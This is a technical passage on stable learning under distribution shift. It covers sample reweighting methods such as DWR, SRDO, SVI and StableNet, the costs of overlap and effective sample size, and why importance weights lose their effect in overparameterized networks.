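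ZIN's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of $Z$. In one task, models had to recognise smiling faces in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender. Ordinary training had a worst-case test accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN did no better with one additional attribute, such as whether the person looked young, but reached 67.3% with seven. IRM, which received the gender labels, reached 75.0%. In another task, models trained on other continents had to identify land cover in Africa from satellite data. ZIN's accuracy was 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training and 64.8% for EIIL. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score with climate to climate's own information about land cover, which violates the first condition.

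A developer cannot confirm the first condition from the data without already knowing which features are invariant. For a mortality model, a developer might choose the date of admission as $Z$. The date violates the condition if treatment improved during the study, because patients with the same records then had different risks in different years. ZIN therefore still depends on knowledge from outside the dataset, although it needs weaker information than environment labels.

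Tan, Yong and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, try to do without $Z$ by learning the assignment from attributes of the inputs that are independent of the target. They prove that this works under certain conditions on the data. Those conditions must exclude at least one of the two worlds, because any split computed from the training data is the same in both. *Invariance Learning based on Label Hierarchy* needs only one environment for the task of interest, but it also uses data with broader category labels from several environments.

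Strong assumptions about the equation can also take the place of a second environment. *Unsupervised domain adaptation under hidden confounding* (2024) considers one input $X$ whose effect $\beta$ on $Y$ is mixed up with that of an unrecorded confounder:

$$Y=\beta X+K\,(X-\mathbb{E}X)+\text{noise}.$$

The regression slope is $\beta+K$, so it does not separate $\beta$ from $K$. But the confounding term has mean zero, so $\mathbb{E}[Y]=\beta\,\mathbb{E}[X]$, and the ratio of the two means gives $\beta$ whenever the mean of $X$ is not zero. This works only because the equation has no intercept. With an unknown intercept, a single environment would no longer determine $\beta$.

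More recent work still builds environments from one dataset but has begun to check them. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) requires that at least one input carry a minimum amount of information about the constructed environment label, because otherwise the invariance penalty has no effect. It also checks that the environments relate to the outcome only through the inputs. These checks can catch a useless partition, but they use only the training data, so they would give the same result in both worlds of the example.

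## Overlap and the price of uneven weights

The theorems about independence weights assume perfect weights and an infinite sample. In a finite sample, perfect weights often don't exist. When they do, they can put so much weight on a few unusual observations that the fitted model predicts worse than one trained with equal weights.

### Combinations that never occur

Reweighting can make a rare combination of inputs count for more only if the sample contains that combination. *Overlap* is the condition that every combination of input values has positive probability in the training distribution. Even when it holds, a finite sample can miss some combinations. For example, overlap holds for ten independent fair binary inputs, but a sample of 2,000 will leave about 145 of the 1,024 combinations, or cells, empty. With 20 inputs there are more than a million cells, and 2,000 samples can fill at most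 0.2% of them.

One empty cell is enough to rule out full independence. Suppose no sample has $X_1=X_2=X_3=1$. Under independence, the weighted share of this combination, which is zero, would equal the product of the weighted shares of $X_1=1$, $X_2=1$ and $X_3=1$, so one of those shares would also have to be zero. The weights would then have to discard every sample in which that input equals 1, and the regression could not estimate that input's effect.

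Lemma 5 of *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* puts a number on the problem. Kuang and colleagues define the imbalance $\alpha$ as the largest of the differences in weighted shares that global balancing tries to remove. If $m$ of the $2^p$ cells are empty, they give it as

$$
\alpha=\begin{cases}
0 & m=0\\[2pt]
\dfrac{2^{p-2}}{2^{p-1}-m}-\dfrac12 & 0<m\le 2^{p-2}\\[8pt]
1-\dfrac{2^{p-1}-m}{3\cdot 2^{p-2}-m} & 2^{p-2}<m<2^{p-1}\\[8pt]
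1 & m\ge 2^{p-1}.
\end{cases}
$$

With three inputs, one empty cell gives an imbalance of $1/6$, or about 0.17. Two empty cells give 0.5, three give 0.67, and four or more give 1. In the one-cell case, if $(1,1,1)$ is empty and the other seven cells have equal weight, $X_2$ equals 1 in one of the three remaining cells with $X_1=1$ and in two of the four with $X_1=0$, so the difference is $1/2-1/3=1/6$.

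The lemma states these values as exact, but its proof assumes equal weights on the non-empty cells and the worst possible placement of the empty ones. Other weights can do better. If only $(1,1,1)$ is missing, we can put all the weight equally on $(0,0,0)$, $(0,1,1)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$. Every pair of inputs is then perfectly balanced and $\alpha$ is zero. But any two inputs determine the third, as in the fractional factorial design with four of the eight combinations, so a regression cannot separate the effect of the third input from that of an omitted product of the other two.

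The lemma is also too pessimistic to judge a dataset by. The simulations in the same paper have at least 20 inputs and at most 4,000 samples, so well over half the cells are empty and the formula always gives the maximum imbalance of 1. Global balancing was still more stable than logistic regression in these simulations. For the WeChat data, Kuang and colleagues tried to secure overlap by keeping only inputs that equal 1 for between 20% and 80% of users. This excludes inputs with a rare value, but some combinations of common values may still never occur.

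### How many samples the weights leave

When every combination is present, the problem becomes one of degree. The *effective sample size* of a weighted dataset is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ equals $n$ for equal weights and 1 if a single sample has all the weight. If every outcome has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted average has noise variance $\sigma^2/n_{\mathrm{eff}}$, the same as a plain average of $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ samples.

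In the three-variable example, the independence weights are 0.556 for 90% of the data and 5 for the other 10%. For 1,000 samples the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is $1{,}000^2/2{,}778=360$. More generally, if $V$ agrees with $S_1S_2$ in a share $q$ of cases, the weights are $0.5/q$ and $0.5/(1-q)$, and

$$\frac{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}{n}=4q(1-q).$$

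| Agreement in training | Weights | What 1,000 samples are worth | Chance that one of the eight combinations is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.556 and 5 | 360 | below 0.1% |
| 95% | 0.526 and 10 | 190 | below 0.1% |
| 99% | 0.505 and 50 | 40 | 29% |
| 99.9% | 0.501 and 500 | 4 | 99.8% |

A strong spurious link leaves few exceptions to learn from, so the method reduces the effective sample size most when it is most needed. The losses also multiply. With three separate unstable inputs, each matching its own omitted product 90% of the time, 1,000 samples are worth as much as $0.36^3\times1{,}000\approx47$ evenly weighted ones.

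Continuous inputs can be worse. Take two normally distributed inputs with correlation $\rho$ and give each sample the product-of-marginals weight. The mean squared weight is

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2]=\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{1-4\rho^2}}.$$

The weighted data keep 88% of their effective size at a correlation of 0.3, 55% at 0.45 and 26% at 0.49. At 0.5 or above the mean squared weight is infinite, even though overlap holds because the density is positive everywhere. Shen and colleagues' existence proof excludes such cases because it requires the ratio between a uniform density and the training density to stay within fixed limits. The proof does not cover their simulation, which uses normal inputs, with a training correlation of 0.8 in one setting. A trained classifier will still produce finite weights there, but they cannot be close to the exact weights on average.

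### Less bias, more variance

The error bound for SRDO, given earlier, contains both sides of this trade. For weights with mean 1, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]/n$ is about $1/n_{\mathrm{eff}}$, so the bound is of order

$$\frac{\delta}{\tilde\gamma}+\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\gamma\sqrt{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the misspecification and $\tilde\gamma^2$ the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix. Making the inputs less correlated raises $\tilde\gamma$, which reduces the bias in the first term. It also lowers $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$. Shen and colleagues conclude that weighting generally increases the variance and that small samples therefore involve a trade-off.

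For normal inputs we can calculate a minimum price. Let $\gamma^2$ be the smallest eigenvalue before weighting, $u$ its eigenvector and $\tilde x$ the centred inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\tilde\gamma^2\le\mathbb{E}\big[w\,(u^{\top}\tilde x)^2\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(u^{\top}\tilde x)^4\big]}=\sqrt3\,\gamma^2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}.$$

Making $\tilde\gamma$ $k$ times as large as $\gamma$ therefore leaves an effective sample size of at most $3n/k^4$. Halving the bias term reduces the effective sample size by at least 81%. For the two inputs with a correlation of 0.99, the tenfold reduction in bias would reduce the effective size of a million samples to at most 300.

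The finite-sample bound of Xu and colleagues adds the cost of estimating the weights. Let $w$ be the ideal weights, $\hat w$ the learned ones and $\epsilon^2=\mathbb{E}[(w-\hat w)^2]$ their mean squared error. With probability at least $1-3e^{-t}$, the squared distance between the learned coefficients and those that the ideal weights would give with infinite data is at most

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\frac{4\hat w_{\max}\sigma^2\,(d+2\sqrt{td}+2t)}{nD}+\frac{8\hat w_{\max}B^2C^2(1+\epsilon)(1+\sqrt{8t})^2}{nD^2}\\
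&\quad+\frac{4\epsilon^2M}{D^2}+o(1/n),\qquad D=\Lambda-\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|X\|^4}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $\hat w_{\max}$ an upper bound on the learned weights, $B$ an upper bound on the length of the input vector, $C$ an upper bound on the linear model's misspecification, $\Lambda$ the smallest eigenvalue of the ideally weighted covariance matrix, and $M$ a constant that depends on the ideal weights. The first line is the error from the finite sample, and the term with $M$ is the error from inaccurate weights.

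The bound applies only if $D$ is positive and $n$ is at least $6\hat w_{\max}B^2(\log d+t)/D$. In the three-variable example, a guarantee that holds with 94.5% probability requires about 460 samples, even if the weights are known perfectly. At 99% agreement it requires about 4,600, because the largest weight is ten times as big. The learned weights must also have a mean squared error below $1/9$. Equal weights have an error of 1.78, so an algorithm has to remove about 94% of that error for the theorem to apply. Xu and colleagues suggest learning the weights with a loss called LSIF, which minimises $\epsilon^2$ directly. In their simulations, every method was worse at picking out the stable inputs when the spurious link was stronger.

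An analyst can also limit the loss of effective sample size in advance by capping the mean squared weight. In DWR, the ceiling $\lambda_3$ keeps the effective sample size above roughly $n/\lambda_3$. Kuang and colleagues show that the correlations still vanish in large samples, but only if $\lambda_3 n$ is much larger than the square of the number of inputs. A low ceiling can also exclude the right weights, as any value below 2.78 does in the three-variable example.

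Kuang and colleagues tested such settings in the deep version of global balancing, using simulated data with 2,000 samples and 20 inputs. Strengthening the penalty on uneven weights at first lowered both the average error and its spread across environments, then raised both. Strengthening the balance requirement kept reducing the spread, but beyond some point the average error began to rise.

### Removing fewer correlations

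Much of the loss in effective sample size brings no benefit, because it comes from DWR and SRDO also making the stable variables independent of one another. Suppose we add two stable inputs to the three-variable example that agree with each other in 95% of cases and are independent of the rest. Removing only the dependence between $V$ and $S_1S_2$ reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 360. Making the two new inputs independent of each other as well reduces it to 68.

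*Stable Learning via Differentiated Variable Decorrelation* (2020) proposes to leave such correlations alone. Its algorithm, DVD, clusters the inputs by how stable their correlations are across environments, then learns weights that remove correlations only between clusters. If height and weight are similarly correlated in every hospital, DVD can keep them in one cluster. DVD also needs unlabelled data from several environments, which a developer with a single dataset does not have. It may also group an unstable input with stable ones if their correlation happens not to change across the available environments.

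Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, try to find out from a single dataset which correlations to keep. Their starting point is that selecting the right inputs requires less than full independence. They study lasso, which adds a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients and so sets some of them to exactly zero. Lasso selects exactly the stable inputs, with a probability that approaches 1, if

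$$\big|\mathrm{Cov}(V,S)\,\mathrm{Cov}(S)^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S)\big|\le 1-\eta$$

for some positive $\eta$. With two uncorrelated stable inputs that both have positive coefficients, an unstable input may have a correlation of up to almost 0.5 with each. With ten such stable inputs the limit is 0.1.

The theorem also assumes that the omitted nonlinear term is uncorrelated with the linear part of the model, which has to include the unstable inputs. In the three-variable example, $V$ has zero covariance with the stable variables, so the inequality holds, but with enough data lasso would keep $V$ because it is correlated with the omitted product.

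Their algorithm, Sparse Variable Independence (SVI), goes round a loop:

1. Learn sample weights with DWR, treating all pairs of inputs alike.
2. Fit a weighted regression in which a gate $\mu_j$ between 0 and 1 multiplies each input, with a penalty for open gates. Read $\mu_j$ as the probability that input $j$ is stable.
3. Learn new weights, this time multiplying the covariance of inputs $i$ and $j$ by $1-\mu_i\mu_j$ in the loss. Return to step 2.

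If two inputs both have gates of 0.9, the factor is 0.19, and the algorithm does little to separate them. If one gate is 0.9 and the other 0.1, the factor is 0.91. After the last round, SVI keeps the inputs whose gates exceed a threshold and trains a new model on them. In the linear tests below, that model is ordinary least squares with equal weights, so the final fit uses the whole sample.

SVI needs no environment labels, but it uses the outcome to choose the weights. A mistake could also reinforce itself, because an unstable input with an open gate keeps its correlations with the stable ones. Yu and colleagues say the loop's convergence is hard to analyse and rely on experiments instead. The nonlinear version uses SRDO for the weights and runs the steps only once.

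### Averaging, capping and filling in

Sample Weight Averaging (SAWA) makes the weights more even without changing the algorithms that learn them. Yu and colleagues run the same algorithm ten times from different random starting points, average each sample's ten weights, and fit the regression with the averages. The runs can be done in parallel, and they found little further improvement beyond ten.

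Averaging sets of weights is valid because many sets solve the same problem. Suppose the weights must make all weighted means of the inputs, and all weighted covariances between them, equal to zero. Each condition is then a linear equation in the weights. With $p$ inputs there are $p(p+1)/2+1$ equations, including the one that fixes the sum of the weights, so ten inputs give 56. If the sample size exceeds the number of equations and a solution exists, there are infinitely many solutions, and the average of any two is also a solution. Its mean squared weight is never higher than the average of the two original mean squared weights.

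The benefit of averaging depends on how much the weights differ between runs. Suppose each set of weights has mean 1 and variance 9, so that the effective sample size is 10% of the actual size, and any two sets have a correlation of 0.3. Averaging ten sets reduces the variance to $9\times(0.1+0.9\times0.3)=3.33$ and raises the effective sample size to 23%. Averaging infinitely many sets would raise it only to 27%. All the runs use the same training data, so averaging cannot correct an error that comes from the sample itself.

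Another option is to cap the weights. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, first estimate the ratio of the test density to a mixture of the test and training densities, which cannot exceed a known limit. They truncate this estimate, convert it back into an ordinary density ratio, and prove optimal or near-optimal convergence rates. The method needs unlabelled inputs from the target distribution. For independence weights, the target is the product of the marginals, which can be sampled by shuffling each column separately, so the method could be tried there without test data. The proof requires the ratio to have a finite moment of order higher than 2, which rules out exact independence weights for normal inputs with a correlation of 0.5 or more.

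Capping the weights brings back some of the bias. In the three-variable example with 99% agreement, lowering the largest weight from 50 to 10 raises the effective sample size from 4% to 29% of the data. The coefficient of $V$ is 0.98 with equal weights, 0 with the uncapped weights and 0.67 with the capped ones.

The invariance method in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* fills sparse regions with artificial samples. It assigns weights to clusters of samples instead of single points, because noise easily distorts single weights. The method needs a validation set and either recorded features of the environment or a way to construct environments. Since the generator learns from the training data, it cannot supply the true outcome for a combination that nobody has observed.

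*Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) transforms the inputs instead of weighting the samples. It uses the Gram–Schmidt process to subtract from each input whatever the earlier ones predict linearly, which makes the inputs uncorrelated and keeps every sample at full weight. This may help with selecting variables, but it does not change least-squares predictions, which are the same for any invertible linear recombination of the inputs.

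### When weighting is worth its price

One test of SAWA compares it with least squares in a setting where reweighting adds a lot of variance. The correlation is 0.9 among the stable inputs and 0.1 among the unstable ones. The outcome is linear in the stable inputs apart from the product $S_1S_2S_3$, and biased selection links a fifth of the inputs to the outcome with a strength of $r=2.1$. Yu and colleagues chose the hyperparameters on data held out from the training environment, so they used no information from the test environments. The table gives the mean error across test environments, with the standard deviation in brackets.

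| Method | 1,000 samples | 15,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.393 (0.057) | 0.382 (0.045) |
| DWR | 0.600 (0.054) | 0.391 (0.038) |
| DWR with SAWA | 0.507 (0.039) | 0.375 (0.026) |
| SRDO | 0.405 (0.034) | 0.428 (0.030) |
| SRDO with SAWA | 0.392 (0.036) | 0.418 (0.030) |
| SVI | 0.376 (0.028) | 0.409 (0.064) |
| SVI with SAWA | 0.359 (0.016) | 0.340 (0.012) |

With 1,000 samples, DWR had a much higher average error than least squares, and its highest error in any test environment was also higher, at 0.701 compared with 0.502. With 15,000 samples, its average error was only slightly higher than that of least squares, and both its spread and its highest error were lower. Averaging the weights helped every method, but only SVI with SAWA clearly beat least squares at both sample sizes. It isn't clear why SRDO and SVI on their own did worse with more data.

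At 2,000 samples, DWR's coefficients were already closer to the truth than least squares', with a total error of 0.693 against 0.815, but its prediction error was higher, at 0.464 against 0.388. A likely reason is that the stable inputs remain strongly correlated in the test environments. The errors in the least squares coefficients tend to cancel when these inputs move together, while DWR fits its coefficients as if the inputs were uncorrelated.

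A stronger spurious link hurt DWR more than least squares. In a second test, with 1,000 samples and correlations of 0.7 within both kinds of input, raising $r$ from 2.1 to 2.5 increased the mean error of DWR from 0.519 to 0.861 and that of least squares from 0.532 to 0.602. SRDO had an error of 0.488 at $r=2.5$. In a nonlinear test with 15,000 samples, a small neural network had an error of 0.221 with equal weights, 0.244 with SRDO and 0.163 with SRDO and SAWA.

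A rough calculation shows when weighting pays. Add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the three-variable example, and let $b$ be the bias in the coefficient of $V$ under equal weights. If the weights remove that bias completely, they make the coefficient more accurate when

$$b^2>\sigma^2\Big(\frac1{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}-\frac1n\Big).$$

With 1,000 samples, the bias must exceed $0.04\sigma$ at 90% agreement and $0.16\sigma$ at 99% for weighting to help. The actual biases are 0.8 and 0.98, so weighting helps unless the noise is very large. But the omitted product in this example is as important as the other terms. When the model is nearly right, the bias may be smaller than the noise that the weights add, in which case equal weights are better.

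An analyst can compute the effective sample size before fitting the regression, without any test data. A low value is a good reason to use equal weights, collect more data or try SVI with averaged weights. A high value is not enough to justify weighting, because weights that have removed no dependence also score well. The analyst also has to check the remaining dependence, including dependence on products of inputs. Someone who already knows that an input is unreliable can leave it out and keep every sample at full weight.

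## Sample weights in deep networks

So far the inputs have been quantities such as age or blood pressure, and the weights have made them independent. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and no single pixel shows a dog or water. A deep network first turns the pixels into a few hundred *features*, numbers that its last layer combines into a prediction. If most dogs in the training photographs are in water, the features that respond to dogs and to water will be correlated, and the network may use both to recognise dogs.

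*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) uses independence weights to reduce the dependence between features learned by a deep network. Its method, StableNet, beat ordinary training in the paper's tests. But a large network can often fit every training image however the images are weighted, and the weights may then have almost no effect on the final model.

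### How StableNet works

DWR removes only covariances between inputs, so it misses the dependence between $S_1$ and $S_1^2-1$. Two variables are independent when every reasonable function of one is uncorrelated with every reasonable function of the other. StableNet checks a small random selection of such functions, known as *random Fourier features*:

$$h(x)=\sqrt2\,\cos(\omega x+\phi),\qquad \omega\sim\mathcal N(0,1),\quad \phi\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0,2\pi).$$

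For a pair of network features $A$ and $B$, the method draws five functions $u_a$ for $A$ and five functions $v_b$ for $B$, and adds up the squares of all 25 covariances:

$$I_{AB}=\sum_{a=1}^{5}\sum_{b=1}^{5}\mathrm{Cov}\big(u_a(A),\,v_b(B)\big)^2 .$$

For independent features this is zero apart from sampling noise. For $S_1$ and $S_1^2-1$ it is positive, although their ordinary covariance is zero.

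StableNet then looks for non-negative sample weights with mean 1 that minimise the sum of $I_{AB}$ over all pairs of features. Training alternates between this step and updating the network on the weighted loss. StableNet uses the weights only during training.

The paper's covariance formula multiplies each function by the sample weight before taking the covariance, so every product contains the squared weight. If two signs agree in 90% of cases, weights that bring this covariance to zero still leave them agreeing in 75% of the weighted data, while independence requires 50%.

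Networks train on small batches of images, and a batch is too small to show how features depend on one another across the whole dataset. StableNet therefore keeps $k$ saved blocks of features and weights, each as large as a batch. It places them next to the current batch, holds the saved weights fixed and optimises only the new ones. Afterwards it updates each saved block with a running average:

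$$Z_G'=\alpha Z_G+(1-\alpha)Z_L,$$

where $Z_L$ holds the features of the current batch and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the old ones fade. The weights follow the same rule. This needs memory for only a few batches, but each saved row mixes the features of different images and no longer describes any one of them. Without saved blocks, accuracy varied noticeably between runs. Larger blocks reduced this variation considerably and raised accuracy slightly.

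The guarantees for independence weights do not apply to StableNet. They assume fixed inputs, but each training step changes the network's features, so weights that balanced the old features may not balance the new ones. The weights would also have to make every pair of features independent. ResNet-18, the standard image network in most of these tests, has 512 features before its last layer, which form 130,816 pairs. That is far more than the number of images in a batch, so the weights can reduce the dependence but are unlikely to remove it.

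StableNet treats only pairs of features, so, like global balancing, it would miss the dependence among $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$ in the three-variable example. If the network had also learned a feature equal to $S_1S_2$, that feature would agree with $V$ in 90% of cases, and the weights could remove the dependence between them. Whether StableNet helps therefore depends on which features the network has already learned.

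### StableNet's results

Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet on PACS, which has seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and on VLCS, which combines photographs of five kinds of object from four collections. They trained on three of the four sources and tested on the fourth. In one set of experiments, one source supplied five times as many training images as each of the others. They also used NICO, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts, such as on grass or in water. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of StableNet and other methods that need no labels for the sources.

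| Test | Plain ResNet-18 | StableNet | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, one dominant source | 72.93 | 79.66 | 76.06 |
| VLCS, one dominant source | 61.54 | 67.99 | 64.54 |
| NICO, one dominant context per class | 51.71 | 59.76 | 57.59 |
| PACS, balanced sources | 79.90 | 84.69 | 85.15 |
| VLCS, balanced sources | 72.48 | 77.65 | 76.18 |

These figures are now dated and come from a small network. The gain over plain ResNet-18 is about 6.5 points with a dominant source and about 5 points with balanced sources, so most of it does not depend on the imbalance. The theory does not explain the gain on new styles either. When the training data contain only photographs, paintings and cartoons, the overlap assumption fails for sketches, because there are no sketches to give more weight to.

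Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the theory, using handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. They gave each digit a dominant background in training and assigned that background to a different digit in the test data. With random backgrounds, StableNet scored 97.4% and an ordinary network 96.9%. When 95% of each digit's training images had the dominant background, StableNet scored 75.5% and the ordinary network 66.1%. StableNet helped more when the misleading link between digit and background was stronger, as expected if the weights were removing that link.

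*NICO++* (2022), a later benchmark of 232,400 photographs from largely the same research group, reports smaller gains for StableNet with the larger ResNet-50. On two ways of dividing the contexts between training and testing, StableNet scored 78.85% and 80.12%, compared with 77.50% and 79.20% for ordinary training. The best methods, which average several versions of a network, reached 79.54% and 80.76%.

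Two further tests used the same photographs. In one, a context that was common for one class in training could appear with another class in the test data and so mislead the model. StableNet scored 77.37% on this test, the best of eleven methods, against 74.19% for ordinary training. The other test ruled out such cases, and StableNet scored 78.19% against 78.01% for ordinary training. This difference between the tests supports the idea behind StableNet better than the averages do.

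The comparison also depends on how well researchers tune ordinary training. *SimpleDG* (2022), which took second place in both tracks of a competition on NICO photographs, found that many specialised methods failed to beat carefully implemented ordinary training. Data augmentation and ensembles improved it further. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached a similar conclusion when they compared nine methods under equal conditions.

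Researchers have applied StableNet's method to other kinds of data and tasks. OOD-GNN combines random Fourier features and sample weights in networks that classify graphs, according to *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning*. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) uses the same combination to keep a model accurate under distribution shift while removing the influence of particular training data from it.

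### Why weights can lose their effect

When a straight line cannot pass through all the points, sample weights determine how far it misses each one, trading larger errors on some points for smaller errors on others. A network that fits every training image perfectly faces no such trade-off. With squared loss, its total loss is zero under any weights, so a weighted and an unweighted objective can have exactly the same solutions.

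The weights also lose their effect under the logistic loss, even though it never reaches zero, because a linear classifier that separates the classes approaches the max-margin solution described earlier. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why the weights do not affect that solution. Giving a sample a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies of a point do not change its distance from the boundary.

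A small example shows how slowly this happens. Suppose every patient has two test results, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an outcome $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. In group A, $x_1=y$ and $x_2=0$. In group B, $x_1=0$ and $x_2=y$. A classifier that predicts the sign of $ax_1+bx_2$ classifies every patient correctly whenever $a$ and $b$ are positive. The max-margin solution has $a=b$.

Of the training patients, 90% are in group A, but at the next hospital 90% are in group B. Importance weights of 1/9 for A and 9 for B give group A 10% of the total weight and group B 90%. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the groups' shares of the weight, the loss is

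$$W_A\log(1+e^{-a})+W_B\log(1+e^{-b}).$$

Starting from zero and taking small steps, gradient descent gives

$$a+e^{a}=1+W_A\,t,\qquad\text{so that } a\approx\log(W_A\,t)\text{ for large }t,$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times their size. The same holds for $b$ with $W_B$. The difference $a-b$ therefore approaches $\log(W_A/W_B)$, which is 2.2 without importance weights and $-2.2$ with them. This gap is permanent, but both coefficients grow without limit, so their ratio approaches 1 in either case. The table uses a step size of 1.

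| Steps | Coefficient for the group with 90% of the weight | Coefficient for the group with 10% | Ratio of smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 0.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 0.84 |

For a new patient with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-0.8$, the unweighted classifier predicts $+1$ from the start. The weighted classifier predicts $-1$ until the ratio reaches 0.8, after about 66,000 steps, and then switches to $+1$. Both classify every training patient correctly throughout, so the switch does not show up in training accuracy.

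In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved that the direction of a linear classifier stops depending on the sample weights when the classes are separable. They extended the result to neural networks under further assumptions about separability.

### What happens in real networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already observed that the influence of weights can fade during training. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small images of each, and repeated the training with 17 pairs of class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data (*epochs*), that number had no clear relation to the weights.

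Networks trained with different sample weights also made similar predictions on individual images. Each of the 17 pairs of weights was run from nine random starting points, and the majority vote of those runs was taken as its prediction. On average, 82% of the pairs agreed on a test image. Networks with the same sample weights but different starting points agreed 78% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the vote removes some randomness from the first, but the sample weights evidently had little effect by then.

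The effect of weights depends on whether the model can separate the training sample, not on whether the classes are truly separable. Byrd and Lipton tested this by flipping 5% of the training labels, so that no rule could be right about every image. The network still memorised the training set, including the wrong labels, and the weights still had surprisingly little effect. The earlier argument about correctly specified models, that weights should not matter because a picture of a cat shows a cat whatever weight it has, therefore cannot explain this result.

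Losing the effect of the weights does no harm if only one model in the family fits the data and that model is correct. In the three-variable example with the product $S_1S_2$ added, a sample with all eight combinations determines the right coefficients under any positive weights. But large networks have many perfect fits, which can differ greatly on new data.

### Waterbirds and the choice between perfect fits

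Researchers often study this choice with Waterbirds, the dataset of pasted birds from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so there are two common groups and two rare ones. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images, with a different mix of groups in the test data. The smallest training group, waterbirds on land, has about 55 images. The dataset is still in use, for example in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026).

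Ordinary training does worse on the rare groups as the correlation between bird and background gets stronger. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) reports a worst-group accuracy of 84.4% at a correlation of 70%, 71.3% at 95%, 48.7% at 99%, and 30.3% at 100%, where the training data contained no exceptions.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested a remedy on models of different sizes: weighting the rare groups more heavily, so that all four groups counted equally. For Waterbirds, they fed each image through a fixed pretrained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from its output, and trained a logistic regression on those features. For CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, they varied the width of a network.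 They also simulated data with 3,000 samples. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Data | Best small model | Large models that fit all training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |
| CelebA | 74.4% | below 40% |
| Simulation | 71.5% | about 45% |

Average accuracy improved with model size in all three cases, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the models that failed on the rare groups. The best small model for Waterbirds used 90 random features and misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group. Because it could not fit every training example, the weights influenced which errors it made.

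Sagawa and colleagues attribute the failure of the large models to a tendency to memorise as few samples as possible. In their simulation, a spurious attribute matches the label in 90% of samples, so a model that predicts from it has to memorise the 300 exceptions. The stable features are noisier, and a simple average of them gives the wrong label for about 16% of samples, so a model that relies on them would have to memorise about 480. If the attribute matched the label in only half the samples, there would be 1,500 exceptions, and relying on the stable features would require less memorisation. When the groups were balanced in the simulation, increasing model size no longer worsened performance on the worst group.

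They make this argument precise for a linear classifier with many noise inputs, which it can use to memorise single samples. Memorising a sample requires larger coefficients, and the max-margin solution keeps the coefficients small. Under strong conditions, including a majority share of at least 2,000 in 2,001, they prove that the worst-group error is at least two thirds when there are enough noise inputs. Without noise inputs, a weighted model in a comparable setting has an error below one quarter. Removing majority samples, unlike weighting them down, lets the model rely on the stable feature with smaller coefficients. The next section returns to that method.

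### Weights that change during training

StableNet recalculates its weights for every batch, and some worst-case methods keep raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. Perhaps such moving weights can avoid the problem. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, show that for a broad class of models they cannot. For a linear model with squared loss, each step of gradient descent is

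$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{(t)}\big(\theta^{(t)}\!\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i ,$$

where $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of sample $i$ at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The weights affect how far the parameters move along each training input $x_i$, but the parameters can only ever move along those inputs. If the model has more parameters than samples and no training input is a combination of the others, exactly one set of parameters within reach fits all the data. Any weighting scheme that brings the training error to zero must end there, including equal weights.

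Zhai and colleagues illustrated the result with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, importance weighting and Group DRO, a worst-case method, all converged to the same parameters. They also proved that the predictions of very wide networks trained with reweighting approach those of networks trained ordinarily, provided that every sample's weight converges to a positive value. For classification, they showed that a linear model converges to the same max-margin direction whether the sample weights change during training or stay fixed.

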